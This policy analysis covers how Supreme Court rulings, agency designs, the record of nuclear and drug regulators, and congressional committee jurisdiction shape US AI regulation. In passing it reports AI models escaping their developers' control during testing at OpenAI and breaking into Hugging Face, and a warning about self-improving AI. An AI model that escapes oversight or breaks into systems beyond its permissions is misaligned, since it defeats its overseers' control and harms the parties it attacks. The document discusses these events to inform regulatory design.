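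## Whether a different agency design would change the priorities

The Congress that meets in January 2027 could also change who regulates AI. If it made an agency responsible for a neglected danger such as loss of control, that danger might get more attention. But recent Supreme Court rulings limit what an AI agency could do on its own initiative and make it very hard to insulate one from presidential control.

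### What the Supreme Court now allows

From 1984 to 2024, judges who found a statute unclear had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was reasonable. This rule, called *Chevron* deference, helped agencies apply old laws to new technology. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). According to SCOTUSblog's summary, judges must now decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority. They may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

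Suppose Congress required a license for every "frontier model" and a company then built an equally dangerous system out of many small models. Before 2024, the agency could have decided that the system needed a license, and a court would have deferred to any reasonable reading of the law. Now a judge would decide, perhaps long after the system's release. When the Supreme Court heard the case about this deference, Justice Elena Kagan raised the example of an AI law with "all kinds of delegations" to agencies, according to WatersTechnology's *Chevron's absence leaves questions for elusive AI regulation in US*. She favored deference, partly because legislators cannot foresee every gap in such a law.

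Congress can get around much of this problem by expressly letting an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. *The Loper Decision Future of AI Regulation*, by the law firm McCarter & English, argues that the ruling changes little if Congress delegates clearly. The New Lines Institute (2024), a think tank, similarly recommended an AI agency with explicit but somewhat flexible authority.

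The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle to an agency that has no such statute. Under the doctrine, Congress must explicitly authorize an agency to decide matters of "vast economic and political significance", as a speaker put it in Catholic University's *The Major Questions Doctrine After Loper Bright*. In 2022 the Supreme Court used it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a vague clause to move power companies from coal to cleaner sources. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no existing agency could require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The FTC can investigate a single company, but it would probably lose in court if it tried to license the whole industry.

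These doctrines favor action on near-term harms, which existing statutes cover more plainly than they cover loss of control. They also give officials another reason to use export controls, which Congress exempted from the usual court review.

The third ruling concerns who controls an agency. A 1914 law let the president fire FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners without claiming any of these grounds. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could do so. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules and sues companies, and that the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises that power. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when designing dozens of commissions.

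A commission that licensed AI models would exercise the same kind of power, so the president could probably fire its members at will too. The Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history, which an AI agency would lack. The president could therefore get an AI commission to act quickly on a new danger, but could also fire commissioners for pursuing dangers that did not worry the president.

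The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes some ways for Congress to limit this control, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present or more than a bare majority of votes. If an AI commission had five members, at most three of them from one party, and needed four votes to act, the president's party would need at least one vote from the other side. But the president could fire the two opposition members and leave their seats empty, as Trump did at the FTC, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The three remaining commissioners would be too few to act. They could not approve a new model if the law required a license before release, or block one if the law allowed release unless the commission objected.

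Precise duties might work better than voting rules. Courts rarely order an agency to bring a particular enforcement case, but they can order it to take a specific step that a statute requires, provided someone has standing to sue. A law that required an agency to test every covered model for named dangers within 60 days would be harder for a president to ignore than a general instruction to promote safety.

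Powers given to an agency are also hard to take back. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto a bill reducing them, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. Legislators considering a strong AI regulator therefore have to think about how presidents they distrust might use it.

### Four ways to organize AI regulation

Most proposals use one of four designs or combine them. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would create a new office in the Commerce Department and also license private assessors.

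| Design | Risks its staff would probably notice first | Main source of expertise | Likely route to capture | What Congress would have to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing agencies, each in its own field | Harm to patients, borrowers, job applicants and consumers | Specialists in medicine, lending or employment | Pressure from the industry each agency already regulates | Funding for technical staff, and new powers where old laws leave gaps |
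| A new agency that licenses frontier models | Dangers that testers can measure before release, such as help with weapons | Its own engineers, many of them hired from AI companies | Staff moving to and from those companies; license terms that only large firms can meet | A statute that creates the agency, requires licenses and says who needs one |
| CAISI with statutory duties | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | CAISI's testers and other federal laboratories | Dependence on developers for access and information | A statute that sets its duties and gives it a right to test models |
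| Private verifiers overseen by government | Physical injury and loss of property | Private auditors | Developers choosing the most lenient verifier | A system for authorizing verifiers and a reason for developers to use them |

Existing agencies have the advantage of knowing how much harm an error can do in their field. The FDA has authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, and its reviewers understand the consequences of a missed tumor better than a general AI office would. An AI company that wanted weak rules everywhere would also have to influence many agencies at once. But this arrangement is weak on general-purpose models, which belong to no particular field during training. More money would help the FDA and the EEOC do their present work but would not make either responsible for a model that escapes during a test.

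Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent licensing agency in September 2023. It would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Developers would have to test models before release and report incidents, and the agency's staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. The proposal therefore covered both catastrophic risk and the kind of facial recognition error that led to wrongful arrests. In 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced systems for risks including loss of control. They were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

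A licensing agency's decisions would also have to survive First Amendment challenges. Courts have not settled whether a language model's output is protected speech. If it is, Mark and Scher expect licensing to be lawful only with clear criteria, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. They think that judges would readily accept the danger of biological weapons as a reason, but that some might find loss of control too abstract. They wrote this before models escaped at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, which gave the government a concrete example of loss of control. Still, an agency that Congress created to prevent loss of control might refuse licenses mainly over weapons, because it could defend those refusals more easily.

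Expanding CAISI would be simpler, since it already has staff and testing agreements. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which two senators from each party reintroduced in early 2026, would authorize CAISI to develop governance standards, according to a press release from Hickenlooper's Senate office (2026). That September, other senators discussed a stronger proposal, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, as Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

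A statute would make CAISI's priorities harder to change. CAISI has none now, so in 2025 the commerce secretary was able to rename it and drop much of its remit by announcement. If Congress listed bias and loss of control among CAISI's duties, a later secretary could not remove them without a new law. But Congress could also write the present emphasis on security into law, which would make discrimination harder to add.

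Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, prefers private verifiers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify that developers meet a high standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would get protection from tort lawsuits over harm their customers caused by misusing a model. Ball wants the bodies to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because developers change their models almost weekly and a threshold for "frontier" models soon goes out of date. Such an examination would cover the testing stage at which OpenAI's models escaped.

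The incentive to join depends on how much a developer fears being sued. Suppose certification costs $20 million a year. If a company sees a 1% annual chance of a $5 billion judgment over customer misuse, its expected loss is $50 million a year, so certification is worth buying. At 0.1%, the expected loss is $5 million, and the company would save money by staying out. The companies that worry least about misuse would then be the least likely to accept inspection.

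Ball's scheme prioritizes physical harm and loss of property. Legislators could add algorithmic bias, but he thinks they would then have to protect certified developers from liability under civil-rights law as well. If makers of hiring software received similar protection, rejected job applicants could lose the ability to bring lawsuits like Derek Mobley's.

Competition between verifiers is the other difficulty. Ball hopes it will produce better methods, and his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but developers would still have a reason to prefer an easy inspector. Aviation gives some grounds for concern. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Independent verifiers would have more distance from the developer than Boeing's staff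 did, but the government would still need enough experts to notice when a verifier was wrong.

### The record of nuclear and drug regulators

Supporters of licensing often use nuclear power, medicine and aviation as models. Mark and Scher discuss the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the FDA and the FAA. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants to regulate frontier models the way nuclear weapons and airplanes are regulated, according to Gioino's *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (2026).

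The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the best evidence that agency design can change priorities. Much of its work concerns accidents that almost never happen, and few officials elsewhere in government spend their careers on something so unlikely. One of its benchmarks is that serious damage to a reactor's core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of that reactor's operation. For the roughly 94 reactors in the United States, that means at most 94 / 10,000 = 0.0094 such accidents a year, or about one a century.

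Nuclear engineers can estimate these probabilities because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable figures for how often AI models evade their developers' control, so an AI regulator with the same mission would find it harder to decide whether a company had done enough.

The NRC's history also supports the complaint about excessive caution. In 2012 it authorized construction of a new power reactor for the first time since 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island, high building costs and weak demand explain much of that gap, but the company NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labor preparing its application for a small reactor design. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

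The same agency has also been too accommodating. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection, because similar reactors had developed cracks. The NRC let the owner wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to save the owner money.

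This happened even though Congress had designed the NRC to resist such pressure. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress split it up because the two jobs conflicted. A regulator inside the Commerce Department would have a similar conflict, since the department also promotes American AI abroad. Trump also weakened the NRC's independence when he fired one of its commissioners in June 2025.

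The FDA has likewise been both too strict and too lenient. In February 2020, its authorization rules slowed laboratories that wanted to use their own coronavirus tests, and it relaxed the rules only at the end of the month. In 2021, it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although none of its 11 outside advisers had accepted the main trial as sufficient evidence that the drug worked. A congressional investigation criticized how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer.

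Money and deadlines may have contributed to errors of the second kind. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the FDA's reviewing, and in return the agency sets target dates for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though the FDA disputed some of the data. An agency that licensed AI models would face even more pressure to be quick, because a standard drug review takes about ten months and many models would be outdated by then.

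It is therefore hard to predict from the FDA and NRC whether an AI licensing agency would be too strict or too weak. But the two examples suggest that Congress can make officials take rare dangers seriously if it gives them that job and enough specialists. Congress may not do this until after a disaster. Mark and Scher point out that it created the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

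### How Congress divides AI among its committees

Congress's structure affects which of these designs could pass. Each committee handles bills in its subject area, called its jurisdiction, and its chair can usually stop a bill by refusing to schedule it. No committee has jurisdiction over AI as a whole.

| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and technical standards | Commerce | Science |
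| Consumer protection | Commerce | Energy and Commerce |
| Export controls | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Job discrimination | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Education and Workforce |
| Copyright and criminal law | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Military AI | Armed Services | Armed Services |

The division of AI work among congressional committees can look arbitrary from outside. In June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on advanced AI chips and China (*At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). The House Judiciary subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name deals mainly with courts and intellectual property (Future of Life Institute, *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, 2026). After the Hugging Face breach, Hawley planned an investigation through a Senate subcommittee on disaster management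 (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

Each subject added to a bill can give another committee chair the power to delay it. A Senate bill on both frontier models and biased hiring would probably involve the Commerce Committee and the labor committee, while a bill on frontier models alone might need only Commerce. This gives sponsors a procedural reason to address near-term and catastrophic risks separately, whatever they think of either. This may be one reason the FRONTIER Act's sponsors kept only the parts of their June draft that concerned the Commerce Department, though they have not said so. The Armed Services committees handle the annual defense bill, which helps explain why so much enacted AI law concerns the military.

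Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by late September 2026 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November, the *New York Times* attributed part of the delay in Congress to disputes between committees over jurisdiction, according to Faisal's *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (2026).

Several Democrats wanted a new Senate committee. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the leaders of both parties to support a bipartisan select committee from the start of the next Congress. He did so after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that companies were rushing to build AI that could improve itself and destroy humanity (*Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office). Faisal writes that Gallego's resolution would let the committee subpoena AI executives.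 In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also called for a dedicated panel (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

The idea became part of a leadership contest after Democrats won the Senate. On 19 November Hickenlooper wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the candidates for majority leader, asking for a "day-one plan" on AI. In the letter, which his Senate office published, he suggested a select committee and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors without human direction. He also mentioned lost entry-level jobs, energy bills and water shortages, but not discrimination, although his state had passed the country's broadest law against it. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) confirmed the proposal and reported that Senate Democrats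 were still debating how to establish guardrails quickly.

The Senate can create a select committee by resolution, without approval from the House or the president. Its members would have more reason to keep working on AI than senators who also have to deal with banks or broadband, and its founders' concerns suggest that it would regularly consider loss of control. The Senate could let it write bills, as it did with the Intelligence Committee in 1976, but Hickenlooper wants an AI committee to "complement" the existing ones, which suggests that they would keep their own power to write bills.

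Their chairs have good reason to insist on it. In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks complained that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. Each chamber then made one committee mainly responsible for homeland security, but other chairs kept much of their jurisdiction. In 2013 a task force counted more than 100 panels with some oversight of the department.
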